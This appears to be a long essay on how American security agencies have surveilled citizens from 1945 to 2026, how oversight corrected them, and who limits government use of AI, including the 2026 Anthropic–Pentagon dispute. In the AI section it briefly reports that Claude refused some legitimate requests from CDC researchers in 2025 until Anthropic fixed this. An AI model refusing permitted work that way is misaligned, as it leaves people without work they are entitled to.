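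The National Security Agency's largest domestic programme, SHAMROCK, began before the agency existed. In August 1945 army officers asked three telegraph companies for copies of foreign governments' messages. The companies' lawyers warned this would be illegal in peacetime, but the companies agreed after asking the attorney general to protect them from lawsuits. Two of them gave the government access to nearly all the international telegrams they carried, including those of ordinary Americans. By the 1970s NSA analysts were reading about 150,000 telegrams a month, according to the Church Committee's *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans*. According to PBS, Senator Church said the programme appeared to violate the Communications Act of 1934 and the Fourth Amendment.

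From 1967 the NSA also searched the messages it intercepted for the names of anti-war and civil rights activists, a project it called MINARET from 1969. Other agencies, mostly the FBI, supplied the list of names. The Church Committee counted about 1,200 Americans on the list over six years, while the NSA's history, which Lawfare quotes, gives more than 1,600 names. The higher figure may include a separate list of 450 suspected drug traffickers. The National Security Archive's *National Security Agency Releases History of Cold War Intelligence Activities* identifies some of the people on the list, including King, Muhammad Ali and Senator Church. The NSA sent out about 2,000 reports and found no significant foreign support for the protesters.

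MINARET ended because of a criminal case in which prosecutors had to find out whether any agency had eavesdropped on the defendants. Through their questions, Henry Petersen, a senior Justice Department official, first learned of the programme. In October 1973 the department told the NSA that the watch lists were of questionable legality. In one case the government dropped its charges after the NSA admitted eavesdropping.

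The CIA also opened and photographed nearly 250,000 letters between 1953 and 1973, and the FBI opened at least 130,000 between 1940 and 1966. In 1970 the heads of both agencies signed a paper in which they falsely told President Nixon that mail opening had stopped and asked to resume it. He agreed but changed his mind five days later, and the CIA continued to open mail.

### How long correction took

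| Case | Start | Exposure | End | Years from start to exposure | Years from start to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage Act cases over speech | 1917 | 1917 | 1921 | 0 | 4 |
| Palmer raids | 1919 | 1919 | 1920 | 0 | 1 |
| Internment of Japanese Americans | 1942 | 1942 | 1946 | 0 | 4 |
| Loyalty programme, until *Cole v. Young* | 1947 | 1947 | 1956 | 0 | 9 |
| FBI mail opening | 1940 | 1975 | 1966 | 35 | 26 |
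| SHAMROCK | 1945 | 1975 | 1975 | 30 | 30 |
| CIA mail opening | 1953 | 1974 | 1973 | 21 | 20 |
| COINTELPRO | 1956 | 1971 | 1971 | 15 | 15 |
| Army files on civilians | about 1965 | 1970 | 1971 | about 5 | about 6 |
| NSA watch list of protesters | 1967 | 1975 | 1973 | 8 | 6 |
| CHAOS | 1967 | 1974 | 1973 | 7 | 6 |

The open measures ended within nine years, whereas four of the seven secret programmes stayed hidden for 15 years or more. The secret programmes took much longer to discover than to stop. Hoover closed COINTELPRO seven weeks after the burglary that exposed it, and the army gave up its files on about 100,000 Americans within two years of a former officer, Christopher Pyle, describing them in a magazine. Officials ended most of the other programmes shortly before the public heard of them, often because they feared imminent exposure. CIA officers who knew that opening mail was illegal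 worried about its "flap potential", meaning the risk of a public scandal.

All seven exposures came between 1970 and 1975, so they are closer to one success for American oversight than to seven. An unpopular war and the Watergate scandal had made reporters, judges and congressmen unusually willing to doubt the government, and one disclosure led to the next. Without the war and Watergate, SHAMROCK might have run for another 30 years. The table also omits any undiscovered programmes, so the real delays may be longer.

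### What held

Elections continued through every war of the century. In 1952 and 1968 Americans voted the president's party out of the White House while their soldiers were fighting in Korea and Vietnam, and the outgoing administrations left office on schedule. No general attempted a coup. When Truman dismissed Douglas MacArthur, the popular commander in Korea, in 1951, MacArthur gave up his command, came home and gave speeches. This supports Aschenbrenner's point that American generals would refuse to seize power, though generals in Canada, Britain and most other established democracies haven't attempted coups either.

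Civilian control of atomic energy is the closest precedent for his single project. The army had built the bomb, and in 1945 the War Department backed a bill that would have let serving officers help run the peacetime programme. Scientists who had worked on the bomb lobbied against the bill. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 instead put five civilian commissioners, confirmed by the Senate, in charge of the programme and set up a joint committee of Congress to oversee them. The commission also held the bombs. Truman refused military leaders' request for custody in 1948, but the armed forces acquired most of the stockpile over the following decade.

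The same law made almost all information about nuclear weapons secret, which gave the civilians a good deal of power over critics. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, advised against rushing to build a hydrogen bomb. In 1954 the commission withdrew his security clearance after a hearing in which its lawyers could use FBI wiretaps and his lawyers could not see some of the evidence. Civilian control, which had worked well against generals, did not protect a dissenter inside the project.

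The courts protected political freedom better in the 1970s than they had in 1919. In June 1971 the Nixon administration tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court ruled against the administration by six votes to three, 17 days after the first article appeared. A year later the Court ruled unanimously that the government needs a warrant to wiretap domestic groups, even when it cites national security. American troops were still in Vietnam at the time of both rulings.

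Soldiers have also protected Americans' rights. In September 1957 the governor of Arkansas used the state's National Guard to keep nine black students out of Central High School in Little Rock. President Eisenhower took command of the Guard and sent about 1,000 paratroopers to escort the students in. The same guardsmen who had kept the students out then protected them under his command. The soldiers' obedience protected the students' rights in this case because of who gave the order, and southern soldiers who refused on principle would have made things worse.

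Some officials refused improper orders from the president. Johnnie Walters, the head of the IRS, received a list of Nixon's enemies from the White House in 1972, locked it in a safe and audited nobody because of it. Hoover himself objected to the 1970 plan to expand illegal spying, probably more to protect the FBI than to protect anyone's rights, and Nixon dropped it.

### The reforms of 1975 to 1978

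In December 1974 Seymour Hersh revealed the CIA's domestic spying in *The New York Times*. Within five weeks the Senate voted 82 to 4 to create the Church Committee. Its work led to permanent intelligence committees in the Senate in 1976 and the House in 1977. In 1976 Edward Levi, President Ford's attorney general, issued guidelines that required the FBI to have specific facts pointing to violence or crime before opening a full domestic security investigation, and the number of such investigations fell by more than 90 percent. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 required agencies to get warrants from a special court before wiretapping people in the United States for intelligence purposes.

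These reforms lasted best where Congress had written them into law. The Church Committee had asked for legislation to control the FBI, but Congress never passed it, so the Levi guidelines remained a policy that any later attorney general could rewrite. Reagan's attorney general loosened them in 1983. That year the FBI began a broad investigation of a group that opposed American policy in El Salvador, and over two years it collected information on more than 2,000 people without finding a crime to prosecute. The group's lawyers obtained the files and published them in 1988, and the FBI's director disciplined six employees. Exposure took five years, which is much better than 15, and it came while the Cold War was still going on. But it required a lawsuit for documents, even though both congressional intelligence committees already existed.

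Canada had a similar experience at about the same time. In 1972 and 1973 the security service of the Royal Canadian Mounted Police burned down a barn to prevent a meeting of radicals, stole dynamite and secretly copied the membership list of the Parti Québécois, a legal party that went on to win Quebec's 1976 election. These acts came to light after a constable, Robert Samson, injured himself with a bomb he was planting outside a businessman's house. At his trial in 1976 he said that he had done worse for the force. The government set up a royal commission under Justice David McDonald, which recommended taking security intelligence away from the police. In 1984 Parliament created a civilian agency by statute, with its own review committee. Congress never passed a comparable statute for the FBI.

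### Who did the restraining

The claim that American institutions have proved themselves can mean either that the constitutional order survived or that the security agencies respected it. There is good evidence that the order survived, since voters could replace the government throughout the century, although most black southerners could not vote until 1965. The agencies' record is much worse. For most of the period, they damaged political competition whenever their leaders or a president wanted them to. Every president from Roosevelt to Nixon received political intelligence from the agencies, and Johnson used the FBI to follow events at his own party's convention in 1964.

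A defender could fairly reply that outsiders are supposed to check the agencies, since nobody expects a police force to judge itself and the constitution assumes that ambitious people will restrain one another. The question is then whether the outsiders could do so. Congress funded COINTELPRO for 15 years without examining it. The people who exposed the secret programmes were mostly burglars, reporters, a former army officer and people with lawsuits, and they depended on luck, such as an office with weak locks or a prosecution that happened to require disclosure.

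A single AI project would be harder to break into than the FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, because tight security is one of Aschenbrenner's main aims. It would also need fewer clerks, agents and telegraph companies, any of which might reveal an abuse. The American record gives some reason to expect that voters, courts and Congress would act against an abuse once they knew of it, but much less reason to expect that they would find out in time.

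## American security agencies and political freedom at home since 2001

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the security agencies again expanded what they did at home, this time under the court and committees that Congress had set up in the 1970s. Their record since then is a better guide to today's institutions than COINTELPRO.

### Bulk telephone records

In October 2001 President Bush secretly authorised the NSA to intercept some of Americans' international calls and emails without warrants, and to collect their telephone records in bulk. *The New York Times* revealed the interception in December 2005, after holding the story for about a year at the White House's request. The government kept the records programme officially secret for much longer. From May 2006 the programme operated under orders that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court renewed roughly every 90 days.

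Each order made a phone company hand over nearly all its calling records every day. The records gave the two numbers, the time and the length of each call, but not what anybody said. The NSA kept them for five years. An analyst who reasonably suspected that a number had links to terrorism could look up everyone it had been in contact with, then their contacts, then the contacts of those people. If each number had 75 new contacts, the third step alone would add more than 420,000 numbers (75³).

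Section 215 of the Patriot Act let the FBI obtain records that were "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. According to Rappler, the government argued in effect that the whole nation's calling records were relevant to every such investigation. Its lawyers reasoned that nobody could know in advance which call would reveal a plotter, so the NSA needed records of every call. The same reasoning would apply to almost any large database. More than a dozen judges approved the programme, but they heard only from the government.

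In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said it did not, at least "not wittingly". Three months later Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists an order from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. Prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act, the law earlier prosecutors had used against Eugene Debs.

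The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a five-member agency that reviews counterterrorism programmes, examined the secret evidence and reported in January 2014. beSpacific's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Issues Report* quotes the board as saying it had not found "a single instance" in which the programme made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation into a threat to the United States. The board found one case in seven years in which the records had arguably helped identify an unknown suspect, but he wasn't planning an attack. Three of the five members concluded that Section 215 did not authorise the programme, and two disagreed.

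By then, EFF (2014) noted, a separate presidential review group and a federal judge had also come out against bulk collection. Another judge had upheld it. A year after the board's report, Common Dreams (2015) found that the recommendation to end the programme was still marked "Not implemented". In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York ruled that Section 215 had never authorised the programme. Congress passed the USA Freedom Act the next month, which left the records with the phone companies and required the NSA to request those connected to particular numbers. The NSA had abandoned this smaller programme by 2019, and Section 215 lapsed in 2020.

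Congress made the correction while the danger persisted, when Islamic State was inspiring attacks in the West. But the programme had little value, so it was easy to give up. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is a harder case, because even many of its critics think it is useful.

### How Section 702 works

Congress passed Section 702 in 2008, partly to legalise the wiretapping that Bush had begun in secret. It lets agencies collect messages inside the United States without a separate court order for each target, if the target is a foreigner abroad.

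Once a year the attorney general and the director of national intelligence ask the surveillance court to approve the kinds of intelligence they want and the rules for handling it. NSA analysts then choose targets they expect to have that intelligence. The targets don't have to be suspected of a crime. The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the director's office estimates that there were 349,823 targets in 2025, up from 268,590 in 2023. The agencies send each target's email addresses or phone numbers to American communications companies, which must hand over the messages.

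If a surveillance target in Karachi emails a cousin in Ohio, the government gets the cousin's side of the conversation too. The FBI receives the messages of only about 3% of targets, those relevant to its own national security investigations, and stores them in a database. An FBI agent can search that database for an American by name, phone number or email address without a judge's approval.

People have argued for nearly two decades about searches of Section 702 data for Americans' messages. Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics* describes the critics' view that such searches turn a power aimed at foreigners into a tool for domestic spying. The government needs a warrant to target an American directly, and critics think it should also need one to look for an American's messages in the data it has already collected. Stewart Baker, a former NSA general counsel, told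 Congress in January 2026 that it would be a mistake to demand a second approval for information the government already holds lawfully, according to KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026). In a case about a Brooklyn man who had supported terrorists, an appeals court ruled in 2019 that a search could be a Fourth Amendment event separate from the original collection. A trial judge later held that the FBI's searches had violated the amendment, but she let the conviction stand.

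### The FBI's searches about Americans

| Year to November | FBI searches about Americans |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

The first two figures come from The Record and the last three from ODNI. The figures count distinct search terms, so an agent who looks up the same address ten times adds only one. The figure for 2021 is so large partly because the FBI ran about 1.9 million searches for possible victims of one foreign hacking campaign. Until that year, the FBI's software also searched Section 702 data by default, even when the agent didn't intend it.

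In an April 2022 opinion, which the government released a year later, the surveillance court reported that more than 278,000 of the searches broke the rules. Agents had looked up people arrested at the George Floyd protests, suspects in the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The Record reports that they also looked up a member of the House Intelligence Committee, and Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public* quotes a letter from advocacy groups that lists journalists and political commentators as well.

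The president's Intelligence Advisory Board blamed the errors on poor understanding of the rules, complacency and a lack of urgency, according to Fox News. That seems fair for most of them, and there is no public evidence that the FBI used the results to sabotage anyone, as it did under COINTELPRO. But a corrupt official would want to search for a candidate's donors, and the FBI's systems didn't stop an analyst from running such a search.

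In April 2024 Congress wrote most of the FBI's new rules into law. Agents now need a supervisor or lawyer to approve a search about an American. With narrow exceptions, they may no longer run a search solely to find evidence of an ordinary crime. The same law widened the range of businesses that the government can force to help, which Goitein (2026), a critic at the Brennan Center, called "dizzying". A proposal to require warrants failed in the House on a 212–212 tie.

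Searches fell about 87%, from 57,094 to 7,413, but the official counts may be too low. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, drawing on reporting by *WIRED*, describes software filters that let analysts pull up Americans' messages without the required approvals or records. One FBI filter listed the people in contact with a target and let agents click on a name to read messages. The surveillance court objected to such tools in March 2026. The public learned of the ruling only because *The New York Times* reported it in April (The American Prospect, 2026). Officials missed a September deadline to declassify it.

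### When the law came due in 2026

Section 702 of FISA was due to expire on 20 April 2026. Trump had told Congress to "KILL FISA" in 2024, but by April 2026 he wanted the section extended without changes. In *Congress Still Has a Chance To Curb Section 702 Surveillance Abuses*, Tuccille (2026) argues that he reversed his position because the spy agencies now worked for him.

Trump could not get the extension of FISA surveillance powers he wanted through a House his own party controlled. Newsmax's *Trump Signs 10-Day FISA Fix After House GOP Revolt* (2026) reports that more than a dozen Republicans blocked a five-year extension and about 20 helped defeat an 18-month one on the same night. Congress passed a ten-day extension instead, then another of 45 days. On 29 April the House voted 235–191 to extend the law to 2029 with tighter controls on FBI searches but no warrant requirement. The bill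 also banned a central bank digital currency, and the Senate refused to take it up.

By June, Democrats were refusing to renew Section 702 after Trump picked Bill Pulte, a housing official, to oversee the intelligence agencies, according to CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026). The House voted down a last extension, and the law lapsed on 12 June for the first time since its enactment in 2008.

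Surveillance under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) continued after the section lapsed. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that court orders already in force stay valid until they expire, and the FISA court had issued a year's worth in March. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of foreign messages collected.

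After Democrats won control of Congress in the November elections, the administration pressed the outgoing Congress to renew the law before they took over. Jim Himes, the Democrat in line to chair the House Intelligence Committee, also wanted this. Himes calls the programme the country's most rigorously overseen, and warned Republicans that the next Congress would pass a very different version of the law. One plan was to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, which would probably deny members a separate vote on warrants. According to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), negotiators had not settled the question by 18 November.

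An expiry date gives Congress leverage, since the administration had to bargain for something it would otherwise have kept. But Congress had still not voted on warrants by then, and the law lapsed largely because of a quarrel over one appointment.

### Buying data instead of asking a judge

Many phone apps record their users' locations and sell the data to data brokers, which resell it. Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026) explains that government agencies can legally buy it without a warrant. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to make a phone company reveal a customer's past movements. Agencies have interpreted the ruling as not applying when they buy similar data on the open market.

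Defenders argue that the FBI should not be barred from buying data that advertisers and foreign governments can buy. Critics answer that the FBI, unlike an advertiser, can arrest people. In 2024 the House passed a bill to require a court order for such purchases, but the Senate never voted on it.

Brokers usually sell location data without names, but that protects people very little. Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues showed in *Unique in the Crowd* (2013) that four places and times were enough to single out 95% of people in a dataset of 1.5 million. An analyst can easily identify a phone's owner from the addresses where the phone is kept at night and during the day. Advisers to the director of national intelligence warned in a 2022 report that purchased data could identify every person who attended a protest.

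Until recently, the cost of analysts' time protected most people. If it took one hour to work out a person's name, habits and opinions from purchased records, covering 260 million American adults would take 130,000 analysts a full year. Language models can do much of that work for a small fraction of the cost. They can also combine people's movements with their purchases and online posts, and make a reasonable guess at their religion or party. The advocacy groups made the same argument in their November letter, and AI analysis of Americans' data was one of the issues in Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Department of War.

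This is a more immediate danger to pluralism than superintelligence. An official could use the models of 2026 to find out which government employees had gone to an opposition rally.

### The overseers since 2025

In January 2025 Trump dismissed the three Democrats on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. That left one member, a Republican, and the board needs three to act. Two of the dismissed members sued. In May a federal judge ruled that their removal was illegal because a board meant to oversee the executive branch had to be independent of it. An appeals court suspended the ruling in July.

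The board's staff still produced a report on Section 702 in April 2026, while Congress was considering whether to renew it. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) reports that they issued it under a "Sub-Quorum Policy". In 2023, when the board had all its members, it had called searches about Americans one of the programme's most serious privacy risks. The 2026 report was much more favourable. The FBI's practices had improved by then, so the staff may well have been right, but nobody on the board was in a position to dissent, as two members had in 2014.

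Trump also dismissed about 17 inspectors general in one night that January, including the Defense Department's. The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons, and he gave neither. Eight of the inspectors general sued. In September 2025 a judge agreed that Trump had broken the law but declined to reinstate them, because he could give notice and dismiss them again a month later.

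The Justice Department's inspector general was not among those dismissed. In an October 2025 review, the inspector general found that the FBI's searches under Section 702 had improved but declined to say that the problems were "entirely in the past" (Roll Call, *Watchdog finds fewer noncompliant FBI searches under Section 702*, 2025). At the Department of Homeland Security, officials dismissed most of the civil rights office's staff in March 2025, shortly before the department's agents confronted protesters in several cities.

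### Soldiers and federal agents at protests

The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 bars the army from enforcing civilian law unless Congress has allowed it. The main exception is the Insurrection Act, which lets the president use troops against rebellion or serious obstruction of the law. State governors normally command the National Guard, but the president can take control of it in some emergencies.

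During the protests over George Floyd's killing in June 2020, Trump considered sending active-duty soldiers into American cities. His defense secretary, Mark Esper, publicly opposed using the Insurrection Act, and Trump didn't invoke it. In July the administration sent border agents and other federal officers to Portland, Oregon, to protect a courthouse that protesters had attacked. Some officers in unmarked vans seized people several streets away. A judge ordered the federal officers not to arrest or use force against journalists and legal observers for doing their work. After *The Washington Post* reported that Homeland Security's intelligence office had compiled reports on two journalists, the department stopped the practice and reassigned the office's head within days.

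Trump met less resistance inside the government in his second term. In June 2025, after protests against immigration raids in Los Angeles, he took control of about 4,000 California Guard members over the governor's objection and sent 700 Marines. No president had called up a state's Guard without the governor's consent since 1965, when Lyndon Johnson used Alabama's to protect civil rights marchers. The administration said that rioters were attacking federal officers and buildings, and that local police had failed to protect them. People had thrown rocks and burned cars, though in a small part of the city.

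Trump relied on a law that lets him call up the Guard during a rebellion, or when he is "unable with the regular forces" to execute federal law. A trial judge ruled against him within a week. An appeals court let the deployment continue and said courts owed the president a great deal of deference, though it rejected his claim that they could not review his decision at all. In September the same judge found that the troops had broken the Posse Comitatus Act by doing police work such as controlling crowds and blocking traffic.

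In August Trump cited a crime emergency and sent the Guard into Washington, where he commands it directly. A judge ruled that deployment unlawful in November, but an appeals court let it continue. That autumn he also tried to use the Guard in Portland and Chicago, again to protect immigration officers and federal buildings. In the Portland case Judge Karin Immergut, a Trump appointee, wrote that Trump's account of the city was "simply untethered to the facts". Another judge stopped the Chicago deployment five days after Trump ordered it.

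In *Trump v. Illinois*, on 23 December 2025, the Supreme Court refused by six votes to three to let the Chicago deployment go ahead. The majority read "regular forces" as probably meaning the professional military. On that reading, Trump could call up the Guard only where those forces could legally enforce the law, and he had not shown that they could do so in Chicago. Eight days later he said he would withdraw the Guard from all three cities.

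The ruling did not cover civilian agents. In January 2026 about 3,000 immigration officers were operating around Minneapolis, and officers shot dead two American citizens, Renee Good and Alex Pretti, within three weeks. Officials said the two had threatened officers, but bystanders' videos cast serious doubt on that. A judge barred the agents from arresting or pepper-spraying peaceful protesters, and an appeals court suspended her order within days. Trump threatened to use the Insurrection Act, and the army put 1,500 soldiers on standby but didn't send them. After large protests and criticism from some Republicans, the administration announced in February that it was ending the operation.

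### The case for the agencies

The agencies' defenders have a good deal of evidence that the rules now work. MLex's *PCLOB says FISA reforms creating positive privacy, civil liberties effects* (2026) reports that more than 99.8% of the agencies' targeting under Section 702 complies with the rules. For the FBI's searches about Americans, The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) gives a compliance rate of 98.5%, and a government fact sheet, *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), gives 98.9%. If the 98.5% rate applied to all 7,413 searches in 2025, about 110 would have been improper, compared with hundreds of thousands a few years earlier. But these rates can't cover searches that software filters kept out of the records.

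The surveillance court also refuses some requests. In February 2025 it refused to approve a plan to use Section 702 against drug traffickers until the NSA and CIA tightened their rules on Americans' information, and it approved the revised plan in April. Outside lawyers must now take part in the court's yearly review of the programme. According to ODNI, from 2023 to 2025 the FBI opened no criminal investigations of Americans that were based on Section 702 data and unrelated to national security.

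The Section 702 programme has stopped attacks. In 2009 the NSA intercepted an email to an al-Qaeda contact in Pakistan from Najibullah Zazi, who was planning to bomb the New York subway, and the FBI arrested him before he could carry out the attack. The Volokh Conspiracy reports that searches about Americans have also helped stop threats to life and infrastructure, and that nearly two-thirds of the president's daily intelligence briefings in 2025 contained Section 702 information. This is a strong argument for collecting foreigners' messages but a weaker one against requiring warrants for searches about Americans, since a warrant rule could make exceptions for emergencies and for searches that protect the victims of an attack.

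### Has correction become faster?

| Case | Start | Exposure | End | Years from start to exposure | Years from start to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiretapping without warrants | 2001 | 2005 | 2007 | 4 | 6 |
| Bulk telephone records | 2001 | 2013 | 2015 | 12 | 14 |
| Purchases of phone location data | about 2017 | 2020 | continuing | about 3 | – |
| Improper FBI searches about protesters | 2020 | 2023 | about 2022 | 3 | about 2 |
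| National Guard in Los Angeles | 2025 | 2025 | 2025 | 0 | less than 1 |

On these figures, correction has become faster. The four secret practices stayed hidden for between three and 12 years, while half of the secret programmes before 2001 lasted 15 years or more before anyone exposed them. Courts ruled on the Guard deployments within days or months, whereas the interned Japanese Americans waited more than two years for the Supreme Court to rule against them.

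The comparison makes the recent period look better than it should, though, because a programme that began in 2015 and stays secret for 20 years can't appear in the table until 2035. Only cases that began soon after 2001 have had time to show a very long delay, and one of those took 12 years to become public.

The way abuses come to light has improved more clearly. Justice Department auditors found many of the FBI's improper searches and reported them to the surveillance court, which described them in opinions that the government later published. Nobody outside the FBI did anything similar during COINTELPRO. But the public learned of the wiretapping and the collection of telephone records through leaks, and the court that was supposed to supervise the records programme had approved it for seven years.

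The targets have also been less political for most of the period. Bulk collection affected everyone, and searches about protesters and donors were a small share of the searches that were run carelessly. That may be changing, because in September 2025 Trump signed a memorandum directing the FBI's terrorism task forces to investigate networks behind political violence. The memorandum listed "anti-Americanism" and "anti-capitalism" among the common threads of that violence, and those terms are about as vague as "New Left" was in 1968.

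Outsiders could not contest the legal basis for the telephone programme because it was a secret interpretation of a public statute. The Guard deployments relied on a published order, and California sued two days after Trump issued it.

Some corrections have lasted much better than others. The NSA has not resumed bulk collection of telephone records under Section 215, as far as is publicly known. The wiretapping continued in a version that Congress made legal. PCLOB and the inspectors general turned out to depend on a president's willingness to leave them in place. No comparable safeguard covers the data that agencies buy. If an agency used AI to sort Americans by their politics from purchased data, it might break no surveillance law, and the auditors who caught the FBI's improper searches would then have no violation to report.

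## Who limits government use of AI

If no surveillance law stops an agency from using AI to sort Americans by their politics, the president can still forbid the practice, the company that supplies the AI can refuse to sell it for that purpose, or the developer can train the model to refuse the task. In 2026 a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tested how well these limits work.

### Statute, policy, contract and training

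| Where the limit sits | Who can change it | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress, with the president's signature or two-thirds of both houses | Usually months or years |
| Executive policy | The president or the head of a department | A day |
| Contract terms | The company and the agency together | Weeks or months |
| Trained refusals | Anyone able to retrain the model, normally its developer | Days to months |

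A statute is the hardest of these to undo, and people can sometimes sue to enforce it. But Congress has passed few statutes on how security agencies use AI. Its defence acts for 2024 and 2025 require the Pentagon to tell Congress when it changes its policy on autonomous weapons and to report on the weapons it approves, but they don't ban any.

A stricter rule is most likely to come through the annual defence and intelligence bills. Congress has to pass them, and Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* points out that provisions are easier to pass in these bills than on their own. In mid-November 2026 Congress was still negotiating the defence bill for fiscal year 2027, so the bill did not yet limit government use of AI.

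A contract limit covers only one company's product, and the company has to learn of a breach before it can object. Breaches are hard for the company to detect when its contract forbids it to keep any data, and Forethought notes that government contracts often do.

A trained refusal takes effect when someone makes a request, even on a classified network that the developer can't see. It can also obstruct legitimate work. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Anthropic's model, Claude, refused some requests from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with the agency to fix this.

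### What presidents have told the agencies

President Biden issued the first broad policy on AI in national security in October 2024. In a memorandum, he told agencies to adopt AI faster, and a framework published with it prohibited some uses. Agencies could not use AI to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, to infer a person's politics or religion from biometric data alone, or to remove humans from the president's decisions to use nuclear weapons. For other risky uses, agencies had to test the system and keep trained people in charge, though their chief AI officers could waive these requirements.

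The word "solely" left a large gap in the ban on tracking, because the ban did not apply when an agency had a second reason to track someone. Hoover's FBI nearly always had a second reason for watching people, such as the suspicion that one of Martin Luther King's advisers was a communist.

Trump revoked Biden's main AI order on his first day back in office. Three days later he told officials to review everything done under it, including the memorandum. Outsiders can't easily tell which of the memorandum's prohibitions the agencies still observe in classified work. In April 2025 the White House budget office kept some safeguards for civilian agencies' riskier uses of AI, but its rules exempt national security systems.

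A Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It makes senior officials review most such weapons but doesn't forbid them, and a defense secretary could rescind it at any time. In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services allow "any lawful use".

Another 2026 executive order gives at least some agencies access to frontier models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them, according to Forethought. Early access should help the government find dangerous abilities and repair its own networks. During that time, an agency could also be using a tool that few people outside the government or the developer have been able to test.

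On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. On 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new "Super Intelligence Force" that would oversee the accord.

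As reported, the accord concerns how companies govern themselves, so it does not limit what agencies do with the companies' models. Because Clayton also coordinates the intelligence agencies, he has little reason to press companies to be stricter with them.

### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic let the military use Claude for purposes including offensive hacking and foreign intelligence analysis, but its terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

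In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. Over the next three months Amodei exchanged draft contract language by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

Amodei argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also thought Claude was too unreliable to choose and kill targets by itself. In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), Anthropic went further and called mass domestic surveillance a violation of fundamental rights. More reliable models might therefore remove the company's objection to autonomous weapons but would not remove its objection to surveillance.

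The Pentagon's main worry was that a company might interfere with its operations. Michael said that at a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders told officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of its two limits. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) notes that media reports in the court record identify the operation as the January capture of Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's leader. Amodei later told the Pentagon he did not object to that use.

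The Pentagon had accepted the two limits for about two years without recording any security concern, and had given Anthropic a top secret clearance while they were in force. This weakens the Pentagon's position, although no commander would want to have to call a supplier in the middle of a battle.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would label it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. On the 26th Amodei said that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

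The next afternoon Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. He called the company's staff "Leftwing nut jobs" and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if they didn't help with the transition. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic.

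Anthropic replied that the law let him restrict only the use of Claude in Pentagon contracts. The formal letter arrived on 4 March, and its language was that narrow, according to *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). But other departments, including the Treasury and Health and Human Services, had already begun to remove Claude, and more than a hundred business customers had asked Anthropic how they would be affected. The company feared losing billions of dollars in revenue that year.

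On 2 March Michael signed the memorandum that called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat", but he still wanted a deal. On 4 March he emailed Amodei that "we are very close here".

### What other companies accepted

At the meeting in February, Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised Anthropic's concerns. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. The agreement allowed use for all lawful purposes and barred OpenAI's models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI added that the Pentagon would not intentionally use the company's models for domestic surveillance of Americans.

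OpenAI also kept its own safety systems and had some of its staff cleared to work on the project. In a leaked memo, Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater". As a competitor who had just lost the customer, he had a motive to criticize it. But OpenAI's limit on weapons is weaker than Anthropic's in one important way, because it depends partly on Pentagon policy. A defense secretary who loosened that policy would loosen the contract too.

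Anthropic's refusal therefore deprived the Pentagon of a supplier it liked, but probably did little to prevent either of the uses at issue. A company can prevent such uses only if its competitors insist on the same limits or its model is much better than theirs.

### Two courts, two answers

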